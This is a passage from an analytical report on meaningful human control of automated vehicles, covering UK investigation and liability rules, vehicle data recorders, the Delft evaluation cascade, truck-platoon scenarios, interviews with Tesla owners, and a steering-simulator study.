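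A separate regulator will decide on penalties. The Department for Transport plans a "data-sharing firewall" to keep the inspectors' evidence from this regulator, and expects the regulator and the inspectors to collect evidence separately. An engineer may speak more freely to an inspector if the answers will not lead to a penalty. But the best account of what a design team understood might then never reach the regulator or a court.

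The regulator will, however, be able to require a company to take reasonable steps to make a particular current or former employee available for questioning. Prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against the person who gave them, except in cases about false or withheld information. This power could provide important evidence that the public investigations of Tempe and San Francisco lacked, since they revealed little about what individual engineers had understood. But the engineers would still be answering after the crash, knowing the outcome.

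Inspectors could also ask about tracing without breaking the rule against blame. They could make a finding about knowledge, such as that nobody who approved the software knew it could lose track of a cyclist, but they would have to leave others to decide whether somebody should have known.

### What the car records and what it leaves out

UN Regulation 157 already provides for a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving. Guidelines for a wider range of automated cars were still being negotiated in late 2025. The table combines the department's account of those guidelines with information on the ordinary event data recorder that many cars have.

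| Record | When it is made | Likely contents |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | While the car drives itself | When self-driving starts and stops; human braking, steering or acceleration; start and end of an emergency manoeuvre; detected collisions |
| Detailed automated-driving data | In a safety-critical event such as a collision | Sensor data, the car's motion, and the braking, steering and acceleration that the software requested |
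| Event data recorder | Shortly before, during and after a crash | Speed, acceleration, braking and airbag deployment |

The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose review led to the Act, also wanted a record of each transition demand. With that and the other timestamps, an investigator could tell which row of the earlier table the cyclist's collision belongs in. The detailed data could show whether the sensors had detected him and whether the software had tried to brake.

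These records are limited even as evidence of the car's behaviour. Several depend on the car detecting that something has happened, so a car that passed within centimetres of a cyclist without detecting him might record no emergency manoeuvre and no collision. A log of one journey also cannot show what the software would have done if the cyclist had been a metre further left, which is the kind of information needed to assess tracking. To find that out, an investigator needs the software itself, a simulation or a large number of comparable journeys.

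The records contain almost nothing useful for tracing. A timestamp can show that a user took the wheel after seven seconds, but not whether that user understood the reason for the takeover request. A recorder in the Tempe car could have shown the one-second delay before braking, but not why Uber's engineers had built it in or whether anyone had objected. Investigators have to look for such reasons in design documents, test reports and interviews.

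The draft UN guidelines set no minimum period for companies to keep the data. The Law Commissions recommended 39 months, which is the usual three-year limit for personal injury claims plus three months to retrieve the data. The government is considering this, as well as a duty to share data with insurers. However, 39 months would be too short for some claims. In England and Wales, people injured as children can usually sue until they turn 21, so a cyclist injured at ten could bring a claim long after the company had deleted the data.

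The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, takes a different approach to missing evidence. If an injured person presents enough evidence for a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume this if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant who shows that a defect or its causal link to the harm is likely can benefit from a presumption on that point. The manufacturer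 can rebut all of these presumptions. A company that failed to produce crash data, as Tesla did for years in the Miami case, would run a serious risk of losing on the question of defect. But the presumption would only replace missing proof of a defect, and the court would still not know what the car's designers had understood. The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where claims against producers rest on older law.

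### Whether a named company is enough for tracing

Naming a self-driving entity closes a legal gap. After a crash, the authorities will know from the register which company to approach, even if a dozen suppliers contributed to the car. The company also cannot use its terms and conditions to shift criminal responsibility for the car's driving back to the user. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had described manufacturers using such terms to shift responsibility to drivers.

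But tracing requires a human being, and the entity can be a company. A company could be solvent, reputable and competent overall while the relevant knowledge was divided between its teams, as may have happened at Uber. The rule about the imaginary driver's state of mind has the same limitation. It makes enforcement easier by letting officials penalise the company without finding anyone who knew about the problem, but it leaves the question of tracing unanswered.

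The Department for Transport's call for evidence suggests that entities might have to submit a documented safety management system that defines individual roles, with responsibilities and competence requirements for each. This would help, because such a document could have named whoever at Uber was supposed to judge whether one person per test car was safe. The document alone would show only that somebody had been given the job, but officials could question that person before authorising the car, when the answers could still change the design.

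The Act also allows regulations requiring a company to nominate an individual, with their consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the government. If the company gives false safety information or withholds safety information it had to provide, the nominated person is also guilty of the offence unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or 14 for the aggravated offence, which applies when accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone.

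Anybody who accepts that role knows, before any crash, that others will hold them responsible. That is much better evidence for the second part of tracing than anything investigators found about the designers in the American cases. But the person is responsible for what the company tells the government, not for how the car drives. These offences would fit conduct like Cruise's incomplete reports to regulators. A company that honestly reported a dangerous weakness would not commit one of these offences, and it could nominate a lawyer who passed on the engineers' findings accurately without understanding them.

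Calvert and colleagues suggested that the officials who approve cars might also be candidates for tracing. The Act makes this more plausible, because it requires officials to judge whether each car or type of car can drive safely and legally, monitor how authorised cars perform and publish an annual report. They will also have the power to demand information, so they will find it even harder than Arizona's officials to use ignorance as an excuse.

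How much they learn may depend on whether companies have to explain their software's decisions. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government did not think explainability needed its own safety principle. The government could still require explanations through the authorisation rules. Otherwise, a car could be authorised because it drives well, even if nobody at the company can explain why it steers left around one cyclist and brakes for another. The company would pay the penalty after a crash, but the gap in moral accountability would remain.

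## Evaluating control at the design stage

British officials deciding whether to authorise a self-driving car will often have no crash to study, and the same is true of manufacturers deciding whether a new system is ready for sale. Meaningful human control is difficult to judge at this stage because its two conditions come from philosophy and were proposed without a way to measure them. Researchers at Delft have proposed a set of properties that designers should aim for, a scoring table for tracing, and evaluations of imagined journeys.

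### The evaluation cascade

Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, describe a method called the evaluation cascade, which turns the tracing condition into a score. It covers four aspects of a system:

- A: the exertion of operational control;
- B: the involvement of a human agent;
- C: that person's ability to understand and use the system;
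- D: that person's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it.

Aspects C and D correspond to the two parts of tracing. Santoni de Sio and colleagues include practical skill as well as knowledge in the first part, so a driver who has memorised the manual but cannot take over in time should get a low score for C.

Evaluators first need to know who and what is involved. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop et al., 2019) breaks an automated driving system down into its core components, mainly in the vehicle and the driver, so that evaluators can follow the chain of control between them. They then score each potential agent, such as the driver or a designer, on each aspect using a six-point scale with a top score of 5.

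For each aspect, only the highest score counts, because one capable person may be enough. The evaluators then work down the table. At each row they compare the new score with the result so far and keep the lower of the two. If the highest scores for the four aspects are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the results are:

- after A: *a*
- after B: min(*a*, *b*)
- after C: min(*a*, *b*, *c*)
- after D: min(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*)

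The last line is the final score for tracing, so a system can do no better than its weakest aspect.

### A car that scored 2 out of 5

The published example is a dual-mode car, which either a person or the car's software can drive.

| Aspect | Score | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 5 | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 | 4 |
| C. Understanding and use of the system | 2 | 2 |
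| D. Understanding of moral responsibility | 2 | 2 |

The 5 means that something is clearly operating the car, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues say is relatively easy to assess. They give this score to the driving software. They also give the software the 4 for human involvement, which is confusing because software is not a human agent. The 4 presumably means that people are largely but not fully involved.

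The score of 2 for understanding means that nobody involved had a good grasp of how the system works in practice and what effects it can have. The 2 for moral responsibility means that nobody had a good grasp of their own moral responsibility for it. Low scores are plausible because, in a focus group also reported in the article, 11 Dutch driving examiners said that nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure that drivers understood their cars' assistance features.

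The drop in score from B to C shows the designer that people are involved in the system but do not understand it well enough. Better training or a clearer display might raise the final score if it improved both C and D, but better sensors would not.

The scenario can largely determine the result, though. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) reports that the cascade's developers applied it by assuming an inattentive driver who struggles to take back control. A low score for that driver's ability follows almost directly from the assumption.

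### What the final score can hide

Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that each aspect takes the highest score among the human agents, but their example uses the software's score for operational control (A). If only people count, a driverless car gets the lowest possible score for A, and the cascade carries that score through to the final result. This contradicts the theory, which allows meaningful human control when nobody is operating the vehicle. If software counts too, almost any working automated car will score 5 for A, so the row adds very little to the evaluation.

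A more serious problem is that the highest scores for C and D can come from different people. Suppose evaluators give a driver and a designer these scores:

| | Driver | Designer | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C. Understanding and use of the system | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| D. Understanding of moral responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 |

If A and B also score 5, the car gets full marks for tracing, even though the driver accepts responsibility without understanding the car and the designer understands it but leaves responsibility to the driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had used nearly the same arrangement to show how a car can fail the tracing condition. Evaluators could fix this by taking the lower of each person's two scores and then using the highest result, which would give this car a 1. This objection follows from the scoring rule and does not come from a published critique.

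The flaw affects high scores much more than low ones, so the cascade identifies weak tracing more reliably than strong tracing. If nobody scores above 2 for understanding the system, nobody can meet both parts of tracing well, but a final score of 5 does not show that anybody meets both well.

Verhagen and colleagues asked five experts on meaningful human control to discuss the cascade as a way of evaluating firefighting robots. Most considered it valuable, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. They preferred to see the score for every aspect, because combining the scores discards information. In the dual-mode car, for example, the result after row D would still have been 2 if the score for moral responsibility had been 5.

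The experts also opposed setting a pass mark. They thought designers should aim for the highest score they can get, and one said the method should inform a decision without automating it. This is good advice for a designer choosing between two versions of a car, but it is less helpful to an official who must authorise or refuse the car and would need some idea of how much tracing is enough.

### Two imagined truck platoons

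*How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) evaluated tracking and tracing in two imagined cases, using words rather than scores. A platoon is a line of trucks that drive close together to reduce air resistance and save fuel. They exchange data by radio, so the trucks behind can match the leader's speed almost immediately. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (2018), by much the same team, considered a gap of 0.3 seconds, which is less than 7 metres at 80 km/h. The driver of a following truck can see little except the truck in front and has no time to react if that truck does something unexpected.

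In the first case, three trucks approach roadworks that close their lane. The leading driver expects the automation to change lanes, begins to doubt that it will, and swerves into the open lane a few tens of metres before the works. The system in the second truck is not designed to copy such a sharp manoeuvre, so it alerts its driver to take over. At 20 metres per second, the driver has 1.5 seconds, or about 30 metres, to respond. The second truck drives into the roadworks and the third follows it.

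Calvert and colleagues found that nobody met the tracing condition. The leading driver had misunderstood what the automation would do. The drivers behind were monitoring their trucks as instructed but could not take over in time. The designers had not built the system for this situation. Someone or something had operational control throughout, but no person had meaningful control, even before the trucks reached the roadworks.

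A simulator study with 22 professional truck drivers, which Calvert and colleagues cite, gives some support to the verdict on the drivers of the following vehicles. Drivers who were monitoring the system took two to three seconds on average to retake control, and those who were not took more than five. The 1.5 seconds in the imagined case would therefore have been too short even for a typical driver who was monitoring the system.

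The verdict on the designers is less convincing. Roadworks are common on motorways, so an engineer who left them out of the operational design domain could have foreseen that a platoon would encounter some. That engineer may have understood both the danger and their own responsibility for it. If so, the engineer's understanding would satisfy the tracing condition, at least under the 2018 definition.

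Calvert and colleagues also concluded that the platoon still generally tracked its drivers' reasons, partly because the emergency manoeuvre was outside its operational design domain. Several of the same researchers, in their article on the three American crashes, had treated a failure to brake or swerve as enough to show that a vehicle did not track human reasons. The Florida car's automation was not designed to respond to crossing trucks either. If researchers who helped to develop the method reached opposite verdicts on such similar failures, other evaluators will probably disagree too.

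In the second case, which involves no crash, the leader of five trucks bound for a seaport takes an earlier exit than planned, hoping to avoid road closures. Some of the drivers behind notice, take the wheel and stay on the motorway. The others follow the leader and end up stranded in a suburb. The company's operations manager holds every late driver responsible.

Calvert and colleagues disagree with the manager. The leading driver chose the exit knowing that other trucks would follow, and so met both parts of the tracing condition. The other drivers could have steered away in principle, but they had very little notice, and their trucks were not designed to respond to their plan to stay on the route. The late delivery exposes a weakness that could be dangerous on another day, even though it would never lead to a safety investigation.

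### Four properties of a well-controlled car

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) ask what designers should aim for. Their team of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers brainstormed ways to satisfy tracking and tracing, and grouped the ideas into four properties. One example is a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. Its driver must stay alert but does not have to hold the wheel. The car does not monitor the driver's attention, and sounds an alarm when it needs help. Its advertising emphasises how much it can do alone.

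**A morally defined operating domain.** An ordinary operational design domain lists the conditions a car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers also to define where and how it ought to operate. They give the example of a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but should not. Designers would have to identify the people the car affects and list situations it should avoid even if it could technically handle them. The Austin school district sought this kind of limit when it asked Waymo to keep its robotaxis off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

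**Shared representations.** The driver and the car's software need compatible information about the task and each other, including, in Verhagen and colleagues' summary, each side's role, capabilities and limitations. The example car fails this requirement because its advertising encourages the driver to overestimate it and it collects no information about whether the driver is alert. Its designers would have to add driver monitoring, correct the advertising and show the driver which hazards the system may miss. McGee similarly overestimated his Tesla when he believed it would stop for a parked car.

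However, Calvert and colleagues warn in their platooning article that a display meant to keep drivers informed can distract them from the road.

**Ability and authority to control.** A person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. The driver of the example car has the authority to take over at any time, but may not be able to after an hour with nothing to do. The designers could make the car warn the driver earlier or handle the emergency itself. This property resembles the newer version of tracing, which requires people to be capable of fulfilling their roles.

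There should be explicit links between what the software does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A car company could record who approved each safety rule, what evidence they had and what they agreed to answer for. With such a record for Uber's one-second delay before braking, investigators would have known whom to question. Inside the car, a clear explanation of why the system is handing over control could help the driver recognise that the next decision is theirs.

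The four properties cover more than the cascade, which leaves out tracking. They work better as instructions to designers than as a test, because they have no scale or rule for deciding when a car has enough of each. Researchers have since used them to develop a questionnaire about people's experience of driving automated cars.

### Roads, safety margins and updates

Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) argue in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* that designers should consider the whole traffic system. They extend the scale of near and distant human reasons to vehicles and infrastructure. A legislator's reasons can influence a car through vehicle approval rules, and a road authority's reasons can influence it through road layout, signs and signals. An evaluator who looked only at the car and its driver would miss a control problem that began with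 worn lane markings.

Other kinds of transport show how much the surroundings matter. In 2018, 64 fully automated metros were operating in 42 cities, and Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident on such a system in which failed automation was the main cause. Metros run on tracks closed to other traffic, and control-room staff watch the trains continuously. Unmanned aircraft, by contrast, have had about 100 times the accident rate of piloted general aircraft, mainly because of poorly designed controls and displays. Cities cannot keep pedestrians off most streets as they do metro tracks, but they could restrict automated cars to simpler roads at first.

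Calvert and colleagues also recommend a safety margin between the reasons built into the software and the human reasons they are supposed to match. They write this as

Reasons(software) → Reasons(human) + *b*

where *b* is a buffer, such as extra time for a handover or a request for the driver to confirm an action. The expression looks mathematical, but it gives no unit for reasons or for *b*, so a designer cannot use it to calculate how many extra seconds a driver needs. Other researchers have tried to score reasons numerically while a car is driving.

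The size of the buffer matters because drivers vary widely in how quickly they take over. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which people took between two and 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. Those were not emergencies, and people may react faster under pressure. Still, a designer who allows only as much time as the average driver needs will leave many others without enough.

The framework also covers changes after a car goes on sale. Designers or regulators can make deliberate changes through software updates or driver training. Drivers, and software that learns, can improve through experience. Calvert and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers who were given only a manual took almost ten times as long as specially trained drivers to give the road their full attention.

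Experience can also lead drivers to trust automation too much. In the earlier pedestrian example, the car had braked correctly at ten crossings, so its driver expected it to brake at the next one. Calvert and colleagues recognise this risk, but they mostly present learning on the road as a way to increase human control. A designer would have to check what drivers are learning.

Self-learning software has a similar problem. Engineers may train one part of the system to detect objects accurately and another to control the car's movement. Each part can do well on its own measure while the car does something no person would want. Calvert and colleagues want designers to make meaningful human control an explicit objective for the whole system. They also encourage governments to consider requiring manufacturers to have an enforceable plan for achieving it.

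### Before anyone is hurt

The main advantage of design-stage evaluation is that a company can act on the result before anyone is hurt. Evaluators can change the takeover time in an imagined platoon with almost no effort, and repeat the exercise with a different road, driver or warning. They can also examine situations too dangerous to stage with real trucks.

The design stage is also a good time to find out what designers and regulators know. Investigators of the American crashes learned little about what individual engineers had understood. An evaluator inside the company could ask the engineer who wrote a braking rule what might go wrong and who would be responsible. The engineer would answer without hindsight about a particular crash and could still change the rule.

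### Judgements that nobody has checked

The cascade's scores are expert opinions. Two careful evaluators could give the same driver very different scores for understanding the system if one thinks access to a manual is enough and the other requires evidence that the driver understood the manual. Because the final result depends on the weakest aspect, a disagreement about one row can change the whole assessment.

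None of the studies discussed here reports testing whether independent evaluators give the same car similar scores, and none compares scores with what later happened on the road. Agreement would be simple to test by having several teams score one specification without seeing each other's answers. A comparison with crashes would be harder to interpret because, as one expert in Verhagen and colleagues' discussion pointed out, a person who is in control can still make a mistake, and a good outcome does not prove that anyone was in control.

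The same discussion produced an idea for making part of the cascade more objective. Evaluators could ask an operator to predict what a robot will do in a particular situation, then let the robot carry out the task. For cars, they could ask drivers whether the automation would stop for a parked vehicle and check their answers with a track test. This would measure one kind of understanding directly, but only for situations the evaluators had thought of.

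Imagined scenarios have the same limitation. An evaluator can vary a pedestrian's position many times and never consider that the pedestrian could be trapped under the car, as happened in the Cruise crash. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that they applied their framework mostly through desk research and simulations, with little feedback from real roads. Some of them had planned a large simulator study, but the pandemic prevented it, and they ran two single-participant studies instead.

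Real drivers may also depart from the role specified for them. In early 2018, Uber's documents on driver training and phone use could have justified high scores for both parts of tracing, but they would not have shown that Vasquez would spend much of her last test drive looking down. Without the research into real drivers that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven called for, a design-stage score is based on how the company hopes drivers will behave.

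*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) lists continued evaluation and updating among the principles for applying the theory. Calvert also finds tracking harder to build into a general framework than tracing, because designers must define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system. A software update can change both how well a car responds to those reasons and what its driver does.

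Calvert and colleagues describe one such change, to the video games in Tesla's cars. Tesla originally blocked games on the central screen while the car was moving, but began allowing them at the end of 2020. It said the games were only for passengers, but nothing stopped drivers from playing while Autopilot was on, and some did. In late 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars, and within a week Tesla changed the software to block the games again. An evaluation of the original design would have shown that drivers could not play games while the car was moving.

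## Evaluating control in ordinary driving

The Delft researchers had applied their theory to past crashes and to hypothetical truck platoons. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from the same university, says that earlier evaluations relied mostly on hypothetical scenarios or on analysis after an incident, and so did not provide the continuous, real-time evaluation needed to judge control in changing traffic. They also left out the experience of people who use these cars every day. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, of which Suryana is a joint first author, adds that analysis after a crash misses the details of how the driver and the automation interact.

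Simeon Calvert led both the 2020 crash analysis and the platooning study that Suryana cites, then supervised the dissertation and co-wrote the two studies meant to improve on the earlier evaluations. Because the researchers were revising their own method, nobody can dismiss the criticism as rivalry. But the same researchers also designed the new evaluations and judged the results.

Their complaint fits the 2020 article, which relied on summaries and press reports, better than it fits crash investigation in general. A good crash record, such as the NTSB's on Tempe, can contain a lot of information about how the driver and car interacted. But it does not cover people who drove the same car on the same road without crashing. An evaluator can imagine an uneventful trip, but must then also assume how alert the driver is.

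### Ninety-nine Tesla owners

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, looked for evidence from everyday driving. They analysed 99 interviews with people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot or with Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a Level 2 system that also follows a route and makes turns on city streets. They excluded four more interviews, which were in German, to avoid translation errors. The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 78 minutes on average. Participants read the questions on their own screens to reduce the interviewer's influence.

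These interviews came from earlier research on how people use the two systems. They were not planned as a test of meaningful human control, and the interviewers did not introduce the concept to participants. Suryana and colleagues later searched the transcripts for passages relevant to tracking or tracing.

For tracking, the researchers considered one human reason, safety, as held by the driver and the manufacturer. They chose to study automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping. A program searched for passages where related words, such as "emergency" and "braking", appeared close together. In each passage, the researchers counted the feature as meeting the manufacturer's expectations if it had behaved as Tesla's website described, and as meeting the driver's if the driver expressed trust or a feeling of safety.

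The answers give four possible combinations. The examples below come from the dissertation, which includes the interview study as a chapter.

| | Driver felt safe or trusted the car | Driver felt unsafe or distrusted the car |
|---|---|---|
| Feature worked as Tesla described | The car braked for a vehicle the driver had not seen; the blind-spot display helped a driver with no peripheral vision on the right | The car warned of a collision with a turning vehicle about 200 metres ahead; it kept to its lane but passed too close to parked cars |
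| Feature did not work as described | No cases | The car braked for nothing ("phantom braking"); sunlight blinded a side camera; the car did not react to a piece of wood on the highway |

More than 80 percent of the passages about lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring described features that met both the manufacturer's and the driver's expectations. Results for emergency braking and collision warnings were much more mixed. Whenever a feature failed to meet the manufacturer's expectations, it also failed to meet the driver's, but some features that worked as Tesla intended still frightened or annoyed people.

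Crash investigators never hear about incidents like the one with the piece of wood, because the driver took over and there was no crash. Interviews can recover such cases, along with the rescues in the top left cell, which is an advantage over Calvert and colleagues' study of three crashes.

The empty cell provides limited reassurance because drivers can report only the failures they notice. If both the car and the driver miss a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the driver will have no failure to report. A week before the Key Largo crash, George McGee might well have told an interviewer that he trusted his Tesla to brake for parked cars, and his answer could have counted as evidence of successful tracking. Suryana accepts part of this point and treats perceived safety as only a partial proxy for tracking, because in situations that do not seem dangerous, drivers may feel safe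 even when the car is not doing what they would have reason to want.

The percentages also count remarks rather than journeys. A driver whose feature works without incident for a year and then brakes for a shadow may mention the feature only because of that error. We therefore cannot calculate a failure rate from these figures, and the interviews do not include the number of hazards that drivers handled successfully.

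### What the owners understood and did

For tracing, Suryana and colleagues considered only the driver, because Tesla's instructions make the driver responsible. They derived three criteria from those instructions:

- knowledge, meaning that the driver stays alert and keeps both hands on the wheel;
- capability, meaning that the driver is ready to correct the car;
- moral awareness, meaning that the driver accepts responsibility for how the car is operating.

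The interviewers asked about these matters directly, including whether participants typically kept their hands on the wheel at all times. According to the dissertation, 39 participants said they drove with both hands on the wheel and 13 said they used one. Some kept a hand there mainly to satisfy the sensor. One participant rested both hands under the wheel on quiet highways and, when a reminder appeared, would "just jiggle the wheel a little bit". Nineteen said they remained in control and responsible, and one participant expected to "lose in court" if they tried to blame Autopilot.

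Twenty-six participants said their alertness depended on whether they were using Autopilot or FSD Beta, and 28 said the same about their readiness to intervene. They generally watched FSD Beta closely because it was new and made mistakes on busy streets. They relaxed when using Autopilot on the highway, and some looked at the scenery or stopped paying full attention on roads they knew. A few said the automation made them more attentive because it handled the steering and left them free to watch the traffic.

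If these accounts are accurate, drivers were better at supervising the system they trusted less. Making a partially automated car more reliable may therefore make its driver less able to deal with the remaining failures. The dissertation's accompanying propositions include the stronger claim that a human operator will keep feeling responsible only if the situation continuously seems hazardous. If true, this is a strong argument against relying on the driver, because few people would buy a car designed to keep them nervous.

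Suryana concludes that Autopilot and FSD Beta do not fully meet the requirements of meaningful human control. Tracking failed in glare, in bad weather, on roads with faded markings and when the car braked for no reason. Tracing failed because drivers followed the safety instructions inconsistently and became less prepared to act as they grew more confident. The dissertation adds that a negative verdict was predictable from how Tesla assigned responsibility, and that the study is valuable because it shows how and when control weakens.

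The verdict on tracing depends heavily on how the researchers measured it. Keeping both hands on the wheel shows that a driver is following Tesla's instructions, but someone who understands the car well may still drive with one hand. If Tesla had written laxer instructions, the same drivers would have scored better without understanding any more about the car. A question about hands would not have revealed McGee's mistake about parked cars. Suryana does cite separate findings that these participants generally understood the systems' limitations.

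Many of the participants might meet the 2018 definition. They knew that the car needed supervision and that others would blame them for a crash, and according to the dissertation, knowing they had to stay alert formally met the condition. They do worse on the newer version because a driver who has stopped watching cannot correct the car in time. Tracing requires only one suitable person. A study of drivers alone could show that many of them were poor candidates, but an engineer at Tesla might still have met the condition, and nobody interviewed the engineers.

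The choice of participants adds uncertainty. Researchers recruited them through Tesla groups on Facebook, Reddit, Discord and similar sites, and through participants' own contacts. Tesla had also selected FSD Beta users, partly by their safety scores. These participants probably know more about their cars than the average owner. If even they relax on the highway, ordinary owners may well do the same, although enthusiasts may also trust the technology more than others do. Drivers interviewed by a researcher on a recorded call also have some reason to exaggerate how often they keep both hands on the wheel.

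The interviews also did not provide the real-time evaluation that the criticism called for, because they recorded what drivers remembered, sometimes months later. These memories covered many more trips than a crash report does, but had none of its precision about what happened in a particular second.

### A failure on every drive

The second study, reported in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, used a driving simulator, where the researchers could measure each movement of the steering wheel and ask about the drive as soon as it ended. Twenty-four people from the student and research community at Delft, aged 23 to 36, wore a virtual-reality headset and drove along a two-way rural road. The car held 50 km/h and the participants had no pedals. Other traffic moved at 40 km/h, so they repeatedly had to overtake and return to their lane before an oncoming vehicle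 arrived.

After four practice runs and one run with manual steering, each participant completed eight automated drives of about 100 seconds. In each drive, the automation behaved as though it had failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision. The researchers call this a silent failure because the automation gave no warning. They had told participants that the system was still in development, could cause collisions and would need correction.

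Half of the automated drives used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation steer at the same time. Motors turn the wheel towards the path the software has chosen, and the driver feels a steady pull, which they can follow or resist.

The other half used traded control, in which the driver and the automation take turns steering. The automation steers until the driver applies a torque of more than 0.2 newton metres to the wheel, then gives up control completely. That torque is roughly what a small apple would produce hanging from the rim of an ordinary-sized wheel. Once the driver has applied less than that for a second, the automation gradually takes over again.

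After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as that they had sufficient control or that the car understood their intentions. The researchers based five of the statements on the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for designers, and added one on safety and one on trust. The table combines their results with figures from an earlier version of the study in the dissertation.

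| | Shared control | Traded control |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster | Slower |
| Greatest force the driver used | Lower | Higher |
| Time to spare before hitting the motorcycle | More | Less |
| Feeling of sufficient control | Higher | About one point lower |
| Feeling of responsibility | High | High, with no significant difference |

Shared control did better on most of these measures, but part of its advantage in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. With shared control, they timed when the driver first resisted the automation, and with traded control, when the driver took over. The greater time to spare is more convincing evidence for shared control because it depends on the positions of the car and the motorcycle.

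The experiment gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that shared control may also protect drivers from complacency. These drivers faced a dangerous failure about every 100 seconds and knew that the car was unreliable, so they had good reason to watch. The driver in the 2016 Florida crash had Autopilot on for 37 minutes. Testing whether shared control keeps people attentive on a trip like that would require participants who had driven for hours, or weeks, without a failure.

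### Feeling understood by a fixed path

The researchers had predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they rated the drive. The results confirmed one of them. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (β = −0.34, p = 0.001).

Conflict between the driver and the automation was measured by multiplying their steering torques whenever these pointed in opposite directions. For example, if the driver turned the wheel left with 2 newton metres while the automation turned it right with 1.5, the conflict was 3. The coefficient β appears to give the change in the ten-point rating for each standard deviation increase in conflict, so the effect is about a third of a point. The p-value means that, if conflict and the rating were unrelated, a result at least this strong would occur in about one in a thousand such studies.

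The drivers' comments support the number. Several said that resistance in the wheel, or a manoeuvre that came too early or too late, made them feel misunderstood. Light steering and small corrections in the direction they already wanted to go made them feel understood.

But the simulated car followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, whatever the driver intended. The researchers conclude that designers could create a sense of mutual understanding by adjusting how the wheel feels, without making the car any more intelligent.

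This is a serious problem for measuring tracking through drivers' ratings. The automation would have acted the same way whatever reasons the driver had, so it was not tracking those reasons. Yet if its motors had been weaker, drivers would probably have felt better understood while it steered them towards the same motorcycle. The conflicting forces on the steering wheel were useful for detecting each disagreement between driver and automation, but not for determining which had the better reason. In this experiment, we know the driver was right because the researchers programmed the automation to be wrong.

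### Feeling in control and being in control

Another of the 15 predictions was that people who reacted quickly would feel more in control, but those who reacted more slowly gave higher ratings (β = 0.24, p = 0.01).

The link with reaction time is much less secure than the one between conflict and feeling understood. Testing 15 predictions at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 gives a better than even chance that at least one link will look significant even if none exists. The version of the study in Suryana's dissertation used a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. Of these two links, only the one between conflict and feeling understood passed it.

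If the link is real, complacency could explain it, because people who feel in control may pay less attention and respond late. The researchers doubt this, since shared control produced both a stronger feeling of control and faster reactions. But their statistical model had already adjusted for the difference between the two modes. Drivers can be quicker on average with shared control and still, within each mode, be slower on the drives where they feel more in control. The dissertation's separate figures for the two modes are both positive, which is consistent with this, although neither is significant by itself.

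The researchers' other explanation is effort. A driver who reacts early needs only a small correction, which is easy to overlook. One who reacts late has to turn the wheel hard, and a large action may produce a stronger sense of having done something. Participants also gave their ratings at the end of the drive, so someone who had just saved a motorcyclist at the last moment may have been judging the rescue.

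Suppose the car starts to drift towards a motorcycle and will hit it in two seconds. One driver reacts after half a second and nudges the wheel. Another reacts after one and a half seconds and has to turn it sharply. Both avoid the collision, but the first had one and a half seconds to spare and the second had only half a second, even though the second may remember the more impressive driving. If the car had been one second from impact instead of two, only the first driver would have avoided the collision.

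Whether a driver is in control depends on what they could have done across a range of circumstances, including ones that did not occur, but their feeling of control comes mostly from the drive they have just had. The driver in the pedestrian example had no reason to feel a loss of control until the car failed to brake. A driver can be in a control gap for months without feeling it, because the gap is an inability to handle an event that has not happened yet.

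*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* states that drivers may feel in control when their ability to influence the outcome is limited, and that high ratings of perceived control do not show that a system meets the conditions for meaningful human control. Drivers can also underestimate their control. For example, a nervous driver with good reactions may report little control over a car they could correct in almost any emergency.

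The paper nevertheless suggests that manufacturers could submit results from such experiments as evidence when they ask regulators to approve a car. Regulators would have to be careful about which results they accepted, because a company could raise its ratings by softening the steering, which might not help a driver avoid a motorcycle. A more useful test would shorten the available time step by step and record the point at which most drivers start to hit things. The experimenters could then compare that point with how much control the drivers thought they had.

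### Responsibility that did not vary

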